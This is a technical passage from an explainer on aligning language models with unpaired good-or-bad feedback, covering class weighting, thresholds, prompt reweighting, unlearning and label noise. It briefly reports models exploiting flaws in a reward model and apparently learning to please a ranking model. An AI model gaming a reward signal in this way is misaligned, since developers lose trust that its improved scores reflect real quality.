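If the threshold is fixed at zero, the implied rewards have to fall instead. Suppose responses A, B and C from the earlier example, which 90%, 50% and 10% of users like, together make up only 1% of the reference model's output, and the other 99% has no labels. With the original labels and beta at 1, the logistic loss is lowest when the policy raises their combined share to 4.8%. After the developer discards nine tenths of the good labels, the loss is lowest when their share falls to 0.48%. Even A becomes slightly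 less probable than under the reference model, and the probability that the three responses lose moves to unlabeled text. With beta at 0.1, a shift of 2.30 in the implied reward changes a response's probability by a factor of ten billion.

The imbalance has an effect from the first update, when every example has the same weight. Training on a dataset with ten bad examples for each good one therefore lowers probabilities ten times as often as it raises them.

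One remedy is to average the loss over each class separately and add the two averages. With 100 good and 1,000 bad examples, each good example then counts ten times as much as a bad one. The best score for a response becomes the log of the ratio of its frequency among the good examples to its frequency among the bad ones. Discarding examples at random doesn't change that ratio. The formula for BCO in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* averages the classes separately. KTO's loss is a single average over all examples, so KTO needs class weights to get the same effect.

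Neither approach supplies the missing information. A heavily weighted thumbs-up is still one person's judgment, and if it is a mistake, the mistake gets the same extra weight. Averaging by class within each batch also makes the updates noisy. At a ratio of 1:10, a batch of 32 examples contains about three good ones on average, and about one batch in 20 contains none.

### KTO's class weights

For $n_D$ desirable and $n_U$ undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the class weights so that

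$$1\le\frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U}\le\frac32.$$

With one good example for every ten bad ones and $\lambda_U=1$, $\lambda_D$ would have to be between 10 and 15. With ten good examples for every bad one and $\lambda_D=1$, $\lambda_U$ would have to be between 6.7 and 10.

KTO can't correct the imbalance by moving its threshold, because the threshold only affects the size of an update. The direction depends on whether the total weight of a response's good labels exceeds that of its bad ones. With balanced data and equal weights, KTO therefore raises the probability of responses with an approval rate above 50%. If nine tenths of the good labels disappear and the weights stay equal, this cut-off rises to 91%, and KTO starts to lower the probability of response A. Setting $\lambda_D$ to 10 brings the cut-off back to 50%, and a value of 15 lowers it to 40%.

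Ethayarajh and colleagues found the recommended range by experiment. They suggest it favors good examples because most benchmarks reward producing good answers more than avoiding bad ones. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, they think a ratio below 1 may work better.

The best ratio within the range depended on the data. On lopsided samples from a mixture of three preference datasets (SHP, Anthropic-HH and OpenAssistant), a weighted ratio of 4:3 in favor of good examples worked best, whichever class was smaller. On lopsided versions of UltraFeedback, 1:1 worked best. Hugging Face recommends ratios from 1:1 to 4:3 in the documentation for its KTO software.

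Ethayarajh and colleagues also varied $\lambda_D$ on the full UltraFeedback data, which has equal numbers of good and bad examples, so with $\lambda_U$ at 1 the weighted ratio is $\lambda_D$ itself:

| $\lambda_D$ | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | BBH (difficult reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 57.4 | 47.0 | 32.2 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 58.3 | 52.0 | 30.3 | 50.6 |
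| 1.00 | 58.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 58.5 | 52.0 | 32.8 | 45.4 |
| 2.00 | 58.1 | 43.0 | 32.1 | 45.3 |

*Scores in percent for Zephyr-β-SFT after KTO training, from Ethayarajh and colleagues.*

Equal weights gave the best score on three of the four tests. Halving the weight of good examples lowered the BBH score by 22 points, and doubling it lowered the GSM8K score by 10.5 points. The general knowledge score barely changed. A $\lambda_D$ of 1.33 is well inside the recommended range but still did much worse than equal weights on BBH. Some of the smaller differences are probably noise.

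### Discarding nine tenths of the good examples

KTO's usual training data come from preference pairs, so its results might depend on having a good and a bad response to each prompt. To test this, Ethayarajh and colleagues randomly discarded growing shares of the good examples before training Llama-7B and kept all the bad ones. At the extreme, they discarded 90% of the good examples, which left one for every ten bad ones, so most bad responses no longer had a good counterpart. They set $\lambda_U$ to 1 and $\lambda_D$ to 13.33, for a weighted ratio of good to bad examples of 4:3.

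Even then, KTO outperformed DPO while training on only 55% as many responses. This is good evidence that KTO doesn't need matched pairs or equal classes, but it doesn't show that the discarded examples were worthless. On complete data, KTO had already beaten DPO by a significant margin on Llama-7B when both were used without ordinary fine-tuning first, so it could have lost some quality and still stayed ahead. The experiment also tested only one model and only a shortage of good examples.

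The discarding was also random, whereas users don't choose at random which messages to rate. King and Zeng warn about this problem with the example of a study that compares liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of healthy Americans. The patients differ in having cancer, but also in having sought medical care and found the right specialist. Similarly, if people press thumbs-up more readily after a friendly email than after a correct function, good labels will be scarcer for code than for emails, even when the responses are equally good. Fithian and Hastie's formula still holds, but the shift differs from prompt to prompt. One weight per class can't correct it, so some methods also weight the prompts.

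### A threshold that drifts

BCO updates its threshold during training by averaging the implied rewards, and the effect of an imbalance depends on how the software computes that average. Suppose good responses have a reward of 1, bad ones have −1, and there are ten bad responses for each good one. If the threshold is the midpoint between the two class averages, it is 0 whatever the ratio. If it is the average over all responses, it is −0.82, close to the reward of the bad responses. But by the intercept argument, when the loss pools all examples, a surplus of bad responses should raise the threshold, whereas averaging over all responses lowers it.

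| Threshold | Weight of one good response | Combined weight of ten bad responses |
|---|---|---|
| −0.82 (average of all rewards) | 0.14 | 4.55 |
| 0 (midpoint of the class averages) | 0.27 | 2.69 |
| 2.30 (midpoint plus log 10) | 0.79 | 0.35 |

*Gradient weights under the logistic loss, for rewards of 1 (good) and −1 (bad).*

With the pooled average as the threshold, the bad responses outweigh the good one by 33 to 1, more than three times the imbalance in the data. As training lowers the bad responses' rewards, the threshold also falls, so they stay close to it and keep much of their weight. Using the midpoint as the threshold avoids this drift, but the loss still needs class weights or separate averages to offset the unequal numbers of good and bad examples.

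KTO's threshold can also drift, because most of the mismatched responses used to estimate it would be bad in this case. Clipping the threshold at zero limits the drift.

*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* describes BCO's threshold as the pooled average, but the formula it gives for that threshold is the midpoint. The paper's own method, C-BPO, trains a model to write like a particular user. It treats the user's past texts as good examples and other people's texts as bad ones, and corrects for the qualities they share. Because other people's texts are far more plentiful, C-BPO keeps a separate moving average of the rewards for each group and sets the threshold at the midpoint of the two averages.

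An ablation tested the separate moving averages on the 40 users with the longest histories, using 0.5 to 1.5 texts by other people for each text by the user. Without separate averages, performance dropped noticeably as the ratio moved away from 1. At a ratio of 1.5 and with little of the user's own writing, it fell below ordinary fine-tuning on the user's texts. Separate averages made the method much less sensitive to the ratio, though the model learned well without them when it had enough of the user's own writing.

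These ratios are mild compared with 1:10, so the experiment provides little evidence about severe imbalance. The comparison may also mix two effects, because the version without moving averages computes its threshold from each batch alone and so loses the smoothing as well as the separation. Even with the moving averages, adding other people's texts helped only when the user had written enough. With less than half of the user's history, a ratio of 1.5 gave worse results than equal numbers.

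### Good examples alone

With only one class, the log of the ratio is infinite, and an ordinary classifier would learn to give every example the same label. A policy trained only on good examples can't do this for all text, because its probabilities sum to one. It can make the good examples more probable only by making other text less probable, much as in ordinary fine-tuning.

A small beta keeps KTO's gradient factors close to their initial value, so good examples keep almost equal weight throughout training. KTO should then behave much like fine-tuning.

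Ethayarajh and colleagues also trained a model with KTO on good examples only. With beta at 0.01, it averaged 29.6 over six tests, compared with 29.7 for fine-tuning on the same data. Raising beta to 0.1, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model, increased the average to 31.1, but only because GSM8K rose from 1.0% to 12.5%. BBH fell from 33.2% to 29.5%, and the win rate in open-ended chat fell from 7.2% to 5.5%. The higher beta therefore changed which abilities improved, without a general gain over fine-tuning.

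BCO's midpoint isn't defined without bad examples. If the software used the average of all rewards instead, the threshold would rise along with the rewards of the good responses. A typical response would then keep about half of its maximum weight throughout training, which again resembles ordinary fine-tuning.

### Bad examples alone

Training only on bad examples is riskier, because a model can avoid them by producing any other text, including nonsense. The simplest way to train on them is gradient ascent, which reverses the fine-tuning update and lowers the examples' log-probabilities without limit.

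Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, studied this in machine unlearning, where the aim is to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training data. They took the DPO loss and dropped the preferred response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[\log\sigma(-\hat r_\theta)\big].$$

Apart from the constant in front, this loss is the logistic loss on bad examples with a threshold of zero. Its gradient is the gradient ascent update multiplied by $2\sigma(\hat r_\theta)$. This factor is 1 at the start of training and falls to 0.013 when a response's implied reward reaches −5. In the limit as beta approaches zero, the factor stays at 1 and the method becomes gradient ascent.

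Zhang and colleagues prove for a simple logistic model that gradient ascent moves the parameters away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while under NPO the distance grows only logarithmically. With NPO, taking ten times as many steps eventually adds only a roughly constant distance. Neither method has a finite optimum, but NPO leaves much more time to stop training before the model breaks down.

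NPO was tested on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Llama-2-7B-chat was first trained on all of the authors and then had to forget some. To pass, it had to behave so much like a model never trained on those authors that a statistical test could not tell the two apart on questions about them. With gradient ascent, the model's general abilities soon collapsed and it wrote gibberish. When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO passed, and KTO was among the methods that failed.

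Good examples still mattered. When 10% of authors were to be forgotten, only NPO with an added loss for imitating the text to be retained passed and largely preserved the model's other abilities. Giving this loss more weight, up to twice that of the NPO loss, improved both forgetting and the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retained text preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. They raised the weight on the retained text to 5 for forgetting 50% of authors and 12 for forgetting 90%.

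Unlearning is easier than alignment in one respect, because a fluent wrong answer about an author the model was meant to forget counts as a success. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) also reports evidence of stable learning with NPO. Its probe of what the model had learned gave positive scores at checkpoints throughout a 70-step run.

Fading updates aren't the only way to prevent a collapse. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, keep the updates at full strength but add a penalty for leaving the reference model. Their method, PMPO, maximizes

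$$w\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\log\pi_\theta]-(1-w)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\log\pi_\theta]-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

where *w* sets the balance between the classes and $\kappa$ the strength of the penalty. Because each class has its own average, the number of examples doesn't affect the balance.

The penalty works because the reference model's output is a mix of good and bad responses. Minimizing the KL term alone would teach the policy to imitate all of it. Subtracting the bad responses in the right proportion leaves the distribution of good ones, $p^+$, even though training uses no good labels. The right $\kappa$ for a prompt is 1 divided by the share of bad responses. In the example with A, B and C, that share is 0.38, so a $\kappa$ of 2.63 makes the best policy exactly $p^+$. With $\kappa$ at 2, the penalty is too weak to stop training from pushing C's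 probability towards zero without limit. If $\kappa$ is below 1, the penalty is too weak on any prompt.

This agrees with what Abdolmaleki and colleagues found on simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure walk. Learning from bad actions alone worked only with $\kappa$ above 1, and without the penalty it could quickly collapse. Learning from good actions alone worked at every value of $\kappa$ they tried, including zero. Their default for bad actions alone was 2, the value the formula also gives for these tasks, because they labeled half of the sampled actions bad.

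Bad examples can be more useful than good ones when the data are poor. In another experiment, a robot had to learn to stack objects from 140,000 recorded attempts, many of them failures. A separate model labeled the actions in the first 40,000 attempts as good or bad. The robot earned an average reward of 24 when it imitated all the recordings and 27 when it imitated only the good actions. It earned 77 when it imitated all the recordings while avoiding the bad actions, and adding the good labels raised this to 93. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say that they built the dataset to make the effect strong, and that it may be weaker in more natural settings.

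They also trained Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, on four of its own responses to each prompt. A reward model labeled the best two good and the worst two bad. The model could learn from either class alone, but it learned faster from both. Using both also led it to exploit flaws in the reward model fastest, as shown by GPT-4's ratings of its responses, which began to fall midway through training.

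## Weights for mismatched prompts and graded scores

Class weights correct for how many labels are good or bad, but not for which prompts the labels come from. Suppose a deployed model writes well and codes badly. Users give it 100 thumbs-up (80 for writing, 20 for code) and 100 thumbs-down (20 for writing, 80 for code). The classes are equally large, yet a classifier given only the prompts could classify 80% of the examples correctly by labeling all the writing good and all the code bad.

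A policy can partly exploit this shortcut by shifting probability from all labeled programs, including the good ones, to unlabeled text. This lowers the loss on the many bad programs, although the model learns little about what separates a working function from a broken one. The bound on the DPO loss doesn't cover such data either.

### Matching the prompts

In the 2024 version of their paper, Jung and colleagues reweight the bad examples so that their prompts follow the same distribution as those of the good examples. Let $p_{\text{good}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{bad}}(x)$ be the probabilities of prompt *x* within each class, and $L(x)$ the average loss on bad responses to that prompt. The bound needs the average of $L$ over the good examples' prompts, but the data contain bad responses to the bad examples' prompts. Multiplying and dividing by $p_{\text{bad}}(x)$ turns one average into the other:

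$$\sum_x p_{\text{good}}(x)\,L(x)=\sum_x p_{\text{bad}}(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{bad}}(x)}\,L(x).$$

Each bad example therefore gets the weight $w(x)=p_{\text{good}}(x)/p_{\text{bad}}(x)$. In the example, this is 0.8/0.2 = 4 for writing and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for code. The 20 bad pieces of writing count as 80 and the 80 bad programs as 20, which matches the numbers of good examples. The type of prompt no longer predicts the label, so the classifier has to use the response.

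Most prompts occur only once, which makes their probabilities hard to estimate separately. The ratio is easier. BCO trains a small classifier to predict whether a prompt came from the good or the bad examples. Its input is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt's meaning. With $n_{\text{good}}$ and $n_{\text{bad}}$ examples in the two classes, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid x)}{P(\text{bad}\mid x)}=\frac{n_{\text{good}}}{n_{\text{bad}}}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{bad}}(x)}.$$

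If the classes are equally large, the first factor is 1 and the classifier's odds are the weight. BCO's derivation makes this assumption.

### Unequal classes

Now suppose there are ten times as many thumbs-down, 200 for writing and 800 for code. The correct weights are still 4 and 0.25, but the classifier's odds are 80/200 = 0.4 and 20/800 = 0.025, which are ten times too small.

The harm depends on how the loss combines the examples. BCO's formula already balances the classes by averaging each one separately, so the extra factor of 0.1 leaves the bad class with a tenth of the good class's influence. In a loss that pools all examples, the 1,000 bad ones would have a total weight of 100, the same as the good ones. The factor then acts as a class weight, and a developer who also multiplied the good examples by ten would correct the imbalance twice. It is safer to remove the factor from the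 prompt weights and correct any class imbalance separately. The factor can be removed by multiplying the odds by $n_{\text{bad}}/n_{\text{good}}$ or by training the prompt classifier on equally many prompts from each class.

### A partial substitute for separate thresholds

With exact weights and balanced classes, the best score for a response is its log-odds of a thumbs-up minus the log-odds for the prompt as a whole, rather than the response's log-odds alone. Subtracting the prompt's log-odds removes some of the variation that a single threshold can't account for.

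In the earlier three-response example, with beta at 1, the easy prompt needed a threshold of −1.57 and the hard prompt needed one of 0.62. Users like 62% of the reference model's responses to the easy prompt and 28% of those to the hard one, which correspond to log-odds of 0.49 and −0.93. With the prompt weights, the thresholds become −1.08 and −0.31. The gap between them shrinks from 2.20 to 0.77, about a third of its original size.

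The same weights would also change which responses KTO makes more likely. With balanced classes, KTO would raise the probability of a response if users like it more often than the average response to that prompt, rather than if more than half of users like it.

### What the prompt weights assume

Both classes must cover the same kinds of prompts. If nobody gives a poem a thumbs-down, there are no bad poems to weight more heavily. The embedding must also capture the relevant differences between prompts. If it separates code from prose but not easy code from hard code, the classes can still differ in difficulty after the correction.

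A prompt classifier can also fit its training data too closely. When every prompt is unique and has one label, a classifier that memorizes the data gives each bad example a weight near zero. The method works only if the classifier generalizes across similar prompts, which means it matches kinds of prompts rather than individual prompts. The strict inequality between the logistic loss and the DPO loss therefore holds only approximately.

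BCO weights the bad examples to match the prompts on which the model already does well. In the example, this cuts code from 80% of the bad examples to 20%, although code is where the model most needs to improve. Weighting the good examples by $p_{\text{bad}}/p_{\text{good}}$ instead would make code 80% of both classes, but the 20 good programs would have to count as 80.

Rare prompts can receive very large weights. Suppose half of the good examples are about writing, but only one of the 100 bad examples is. That example gets a weight of 50, and each of the other bad examples gets about 0.5. A standard formula for effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives about 4. The weighted average over the 100 bad examples is therefore about as noisy as an average over four equally weighted examples.

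The BCO software from Hugging Face limits the weights to between 0.5 and 10 by default and uses 1,024 prompts to train the classifier. In this case the upper limit would raise the effective sample size to about 29, but writing would make up only a sixth of the weighted bad examples instead of half. The lower limit could also cancel the correction when the classes are unequal. If the odds still contained the factor of 0.1, writing and code in the 1:10 example would both receive a weight of 0.5.

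### Evidence for the prompt weights

Jung and colleagues tested the prompt weights and the moving threshold separately and together:

| | Without prompt weights | With prompt weights |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold at zero | 12.18 | 14.84 |
| Moving threshold | 13.75 | 16.16 |

*Win rates against gpt-3.5-turbo in percent, from Jung and colleagues.*

The weights added 2.7 points without the moving threshold and 2.4 with it. The two techniques seem to fix mostly different problems, since their separate gains add up to 4.2 points, close to the combined gain of 4.0.

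However, the evidence is limited. All four models started from the same small base model, and even the best lost about five in six comparisons. Detecting such small differences also requires large test sets. If each model answered a separate random sample of prompts, distinguishing 12.18% from 14.84% at the usual significance level would take about 1,300 comparisons per model, and distinguishing 14.84% from 16.16% would take about 6,000. Using the same prompts for every model would reduce these numbers.

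The 2025 version of the paper drops the prompt weights and keeps only the moving threshold, so *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* describes BCO without them. Hugging Face still offers the weights as an option and recommends them when the two sets of prompts differ a lot. Jung and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is the lack of real-world benchmarks with binary labels, and the prompt weights are the part of BCO that most needs testing on one.

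### Cutting a rating in two

A cut-off on ratings can create mismatched prompts. For the 2025 version, Jung and colleagues converted HelpSteer2, a public dataset with two responses per prompt, each rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. They labeled a 4 good and anything lower bad. To compare BCO and KTO with DPO, they kept only prompts whose two responses had different ratings. This left 7,221 pairs, or 14,442 responses, 38.65% of them good.

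Because 4 is the highest rating and ties were removed, no prompt could have two good responses. About 5,580 prompts had one good and one bad response, and the remaining 1,640, or 23%, had two bad ones. For those 1,640, the binary labels no longer show which response was better, although DPO could still learn from the pair. Exact prompt weights would make this worse by giving both responses zero weight, because none of these prompts appears among the good examples.

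The cut-off also discards the distance between scores, since a 3 gets the same label as a 0 but the opposite label from a 4. Paired preferences keep the order of the two ratings but not the size of the gap.

The cut-off also determines the class sizes. Jung and colleagues oversampled the good responses for BCO. For KTO, they report a weight of 1.58 on the *bad* class, which was already the larger one. If this isn't a misprint, bad responses outweighed good ones 2.5 to 1, far outside the range that KTO's inventors recommend. In that case, KTO's results on HelpSteer2 would be a poor guide to the method.

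### Weighting by distance from the cut-off

A developer can recover some of the lost information by weighting each example by its distance from the cut-off. If *r* is the rating and *c* the cut-off, the label is the sign of $r-c$ and the weight is $|r-c|$. At the start of training, with all implied rewards and the threshold at zero, the logistic loss then changes the parameters in proportion to

$$(r-c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

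So the first update is the same as in a method that uses the rating as the reward and *c* as the baseline. Later updates differ because the logistic loss reduces the weight of examples that the classifier already gets right.

Distance weights matter most when raters disagree about a response. Suppose three people rate the same answer 4, 4 and 0, and the cut-off is 3.5. Simple labels give two good votes and one bad, so the first update raises the answer's probability. With distance weights, the two good votes have a combined weight of 1 and the bad vote has a weight of 3.5, so the first update lowers it. The direction of that update depends on the majority vote with simple labels, but with distance weights it depends on whether the average rating, here 2.67, is above the cut-off.

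With these weights, every step of the rating scale counts equally, although the step from 3 to 4 may mean something quite different from the step from 0 to 1. The weights can also unbalance the classes. With a cut-off of 3.5, every good response has a weight of 0.5, while a bad one can have up to 3.5. Rescaling the weights within each class restores the balance, but then the direction of the update no longer depends only on the majority or the average.

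### Reward differences in KTO

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF*, tested a related idea on pairs. A reward model scores both responses, and the pair's weight is the difference between the scores, raised to a power between 0 and 1. For KTO, they split each pair and gave both responses this weight. A good response therefore counts for more when it was paired with a terrible one than with one nearly as good.

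They trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, for one pass through Anthropic-HH. When the model always chose the most likely next token, KTO raised the average score from a reward model from 0.207 to 0.227, and the weights raised it further to 0.243. Three language models also compared the versions on 300 prompts:

| Judge | Weighted KTO better | Tie | Plain KTO better |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 38.0 | 26.7 | 35.3 |
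| ChatGPT | 46.0 | 43.3 | 10.7 |
| KIMI | 27.7 | 46.0 | 26.3 |
| Majority vote | 47.0 | 24.0 | 29.0 |

*Percent of comparisons, from Wang and colleagues.*

Only ChatGPT's judgments clearly favor the weighted version. GPT-4's favor it by eight prompts out of 300 and KIMI's by four, which could easily be chance, so the majority vote is weaker evidence than it looks.

The weights also depend on the reward model's accuracy. The reward model trained from Alpaca-7B agreed with the human preference on 67.5% of held-out pairs. On the rest, the difference has the wrong sign, so the formula gives either a negative weight, which reverses the update, or the root of a negative number. The method also needs two responses to each prompt, so it can't weight a thumbs-up on a prompt's only response.

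### Weights from users' habits

Newer schemes for unpaired data base their weights on user behavior. Two of them come from work on Xiaobu, OPPO's phone assistant, which has over 150 million monthly users. Both train a model to suggest queries that users can tap, and label a whole set of suggestions good if the user taps any of them, so the label doesn't show which suggestion the user tapped.

In *ToolRec*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) reason that a tap from someone who rarely taps is strong evidence of a good suggestion, while the lack of a tap from the same person is only weak evidence of a bad one. They give rare tappers' good examples a weight of up to 1.25 and their bad ones as little as 0.75, and do the reverse for frequent tappers. A second weight applies to suggestions that trigger a phone function, such as clearing storage. It can reach 2.25 if the user taps the suggestion and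 is zero if the user doesn't, which removes all negative evidence about such suggestions. This second weight reflects which suggestions the developers want to promote more than how reliable the label is.

The final weight is the larger of the two for good examples and the smaller for bad ones. Since the second weight is never below 1 for a good example or above 1 for a bad one, this rule cancels the half of the first scheme that discounts a frequent tapper's taps and gives extra weight to their silence. The rule also shifts the balance toward good examples, whose final weights range from 1 to 2.25, while those of bad examples range from 0 to 1. Luo and colleagues didn't compare it with a simple class weight that favors good examples to the same degree.

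In a week-long live test in April 2026, the click-through rate was 30.95% for the untrained base model, 31.67% with plain KTO and 31.98% with the weights, a relative improvement of 1.0% over plain KTO. In an ablation the following week, the rate was 30.51% with plain KTO and 32.26% with the weights, a relative improvement of 5.7%. Each version received hundreds of thousands of clicks, so the gap between the two improvements is unlikely to be due to chance, and the size of the benefit is unclear.

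*InitGen* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with the suggestions that Xiaobu shows before the user has typed anything. The model writes five suggestions and the app displays at most three, so the label also covers suggestions that the user never saw. Groups of users who rarely tap get a higher weight for both labels, to keep the most active users from dominating the data. When these users don't tap, the example therefore counts for more than average, whereas in ToolRec it counts for less.

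ToolRec reports that user weights alone raised the click-through rate from 30.51% to 30.90% in its ablation. InitGen reports that its user weights raised the rate from 1.06% to 1.12%, with nearly all of the improvement coming from users who had tapped less than average in the past. The two products differ too much for these results to show which way of treating missing clicks is better.

InitGen's other weight had a larger effect, with a relative gain of 19.6%. It is the average score that the app's ranking model gave to the displayed suggestions, which Shi and colleagues use to measure how far to trust the label. But the ranking model also helps determine which suggestions appear. After the change, the app displayed between 9.7% and 28.2% more of the language model's suggestions each day, so the language model may partly have learned to produce suggestions that the ranking model scores highly.

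## Random label errors and annotators who disagree

Xiaobu's developers weighted labels by how far they trusted them. But the data often doesn't show which labels to trust, because a user who hits the wrong button leaves the same record as one who hits it deliberately. In the simplest model of such mistakes, each correct label has a probability epsilon ($\epsilon$) of being flipped to its opposite, regardless of the prompt or response. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) uses the same definition for paired preferences, where a flip swaps the preferred and rejected responses.

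*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the noise rate in most real preference annotations between 5% and 20%, while Im and Li cite concerns that the rate in Anthropic-HH is above 25%.

### The same optimum with and without flips

Let *s* be a response's score in the direction of its correct label. For a good response this is the implied reward minus the threshold, and for a bad one it is the threshold minus the implied reward. With equal class weights of 1, KTO's loss is $\ell(s)=1-\sigma(s)$. Since $\sigma(-s)=1-\sigma(s)$,

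$$\ell(s)+\ell(-s)=1.$$

A loss whose values at *s* and −*s* have a constant sum is called symmetric. A flipped label turns $\ell(s)$ into $\ell(-s)$, so the expected loss with flips is

$$(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(s)+\epsilon\,\ell(-s)=(1-2\epsilon)\,\ell(s)+\epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, the noisy loss is 0.6 times the clean loss plus 0.2. A score of 2 has a clean loss of 0.12 and a noisy loss of 0.27, while a score of −2 has a clean loss of 0.88 and a noisy loss of 0.73. The same formula applies to every policy's average loss, so the policy with the lowest clean loss also has the lowest noisy loss, as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

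The logistic loss has no such property. Because $-\log\sigma(-s)=-\log\sigma(s)+s$, its expected value with flips is

$$-\log\sigma(s)+\epsilon s.$$

Flips therefore penalize confident correct scores. At $\epsilon=0.2$, the loss is lowest at a score of 1.39, where the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 80%. Suppose a good response has a score of 3 and five labels, one of them flipped. The four correct labels push the score up with a combined weight of 0.19, and the flipped one pushes it down with a weight of 0.95. Under the sigmoid loss, each label has a weight of 0.045, and the four correct labels outweigh the flipped one at any score.

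In the earlier three-response example, flips change the recorded approval rates from 90%, 50% and 10% to 74%, 50% and 26%. With beta at 1 and the right threshold, the logistic loss's target policy changes from 0.933, 0.062 and 0.005 to 0.794, 0.167 and 0.039. The ranking stays the same, and in this example the flips have the same effect as raising beta to 2.1, so a developer could undo it with a lower beta. With a threshold of zero, the sigmoid loss still leads to a policy that always writes A, partly because it ignores the difference between 60% and 90% approval even without flips. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove a similar trade-off for pairs, where symmetric losses recover the ranking of responses but not the size of the reward differences.

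Symmetry alone doesn't make a loss usable. According to *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026), the only convex symmetric loss for two classes is a straight line. KTO's linear variant used such a loss, and it collapsed on BBH even without added label flips.

The logistic loss is also nearly symmetric while scores are small. The sum of its values at *s* and −*s* is 1.39 when *s* is 0, 1.63 when *s* is 1, and 5.01 when *s* is 5. A short training run may therefore tolerate flipped labels under either loss. Im and Li prove a similar result for pairs, using DPO and related methods after a limited number of steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. If the preferences are easy to tell apart, the error on new pairs stays near zero up to a flip rate just below one half, and this limit gets closer to one half as the dataset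 grows. Their proof assumes single-token responses and prompts that fall into two clusters with opposite preferences, which is far simpler than open-ended chat.

A developer who knows the flip rate can also correct the logistic loss directly. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, did this for pairs, and the same algebra works for single labels. If $\tilde s$ is the score in the direction of the recorded label, the corrected loss is

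$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\big(-\log\sigma(\tilde s)\big)-\epsilon\big(-\log\sigma(-\tilde s)\big)}{1-2\epsilon}=-\log\sigma(\tilde s)-\frac{\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}\,\tilde s.$$

The corrected loss, averaged over random label flips, equals the logistic loss on clean labels. At $\epsilon=0.2$ the correction subtracts a third of the score, so the loss has no lower limit. If each response has only one label, a flexible model can keep lowering the loss by becoming more confident in every recorded label, including the wrong ones.

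### Unequal rates, unequal weights and limited data

The result for the sigmoid loss requires equal flip rates for both classes. Suppose 30% of good labels turn into bad ones but only 10% of bad labels turn into good ones. A response that 60% of users like has a recorded approval rate of 46%, so KTO lowers its probability. The cut-off for raising a response's probability has moved from 50% true approval to 67%. Giving good labels 1.5 times the weight of bad ones would restore the 50% cut-off, but a developer needs to know both flip rates to choose that weight.

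Pairs avoid this problem when the flip rates depend only on whether the better response is listed first or second. Nishimori and colleagues prove that randomly swapping the two responses, along with the label, merges the two rates into one average rate. For example, if the first response is better in 80% of pairs and half of the remaining 20% have the wrong label, swapping makes the errors equivalent to a uniform flip rate of 10%. Swapping can't be used with good-or-bad labels because each label applies to only one response.

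The result also fails when the class weights are unequal, and KTO needs unequal weights when the classes are unbalanced. Suppose a dataset has 100 truly good responses and 1,000 truly bad ones, and 20% of the labels are flipped. It then contains 280 good labels, 200 of them wrong, and 820 bad labels. With $\lambda_U=1$, the rule from KTO's inventors gives a $\lambda_D$ between 2.9 and 4.4. A truly bad response has an 80% chance of a bad label with weight 1 and a 20% chance of a good label with weight $\lambda_D$. The net downward push is therefore $0.8-0.2\lambda_D$, which is 0.21 at the lower end of the range and slightly negative at the upper end, where KTO would on average make bad responses *more* probable.

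Real errors also tend to cluster on close calls. In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) model this for pairs by making a flipped label more likely when the two responses have similar rewards. For single labels under the sigmoid loss, a response's weight shrinks as its flip rate rises. A clear case with 5% flips keeps 0.9 of its weight, and a borderline case with 40% flips keeps 0.2. On average, training still pushes each response in the right direction. But a language model can't adjust every response separately, so the new weights can change which policy is best overall.

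Finally, the equation describes an average over unlimited labels. Flips at a rate of 0.2 shrink the useful signal to 0.6 of its size but leave about as much random variation, so a developer needs roughly $1/0.6^2$, or 2.8, times as many labels for the same precision. At a rate of 0.4, the factor is 25. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound for their corrected DPO loss that implies the same factors. It is proportional to $\frac{1}{1-2\epsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$ for *n* pairs, *d* parameters and a flip rate of $\epsilon$.

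### Wrong labels and hard examples

Ethayarajh and colleagues instead argue that KTO is robust because it makes only tiny updates on badly misclassified examples. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) uses a related criterion, which it calls the redescending property, for pairs with flipped labels.

Symmetry is a separate property from ignoring examples. At any given distance from the threshold, KTO gives correct and flipped labels the same weight, so flipped labels cancel against correct ones even where neither is ignored. The linear loss is also symmetric, though it never ignores any example.

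Ignoring an example is sensible if the classifier is right about it. Suppose a response is labeled good but its reward is 5 below the threshold, so the classifier gives it a 0.7% chance of being good. If that probability is accurate and 20% of labels are flipped, the label has a 97% chance of being wrong.

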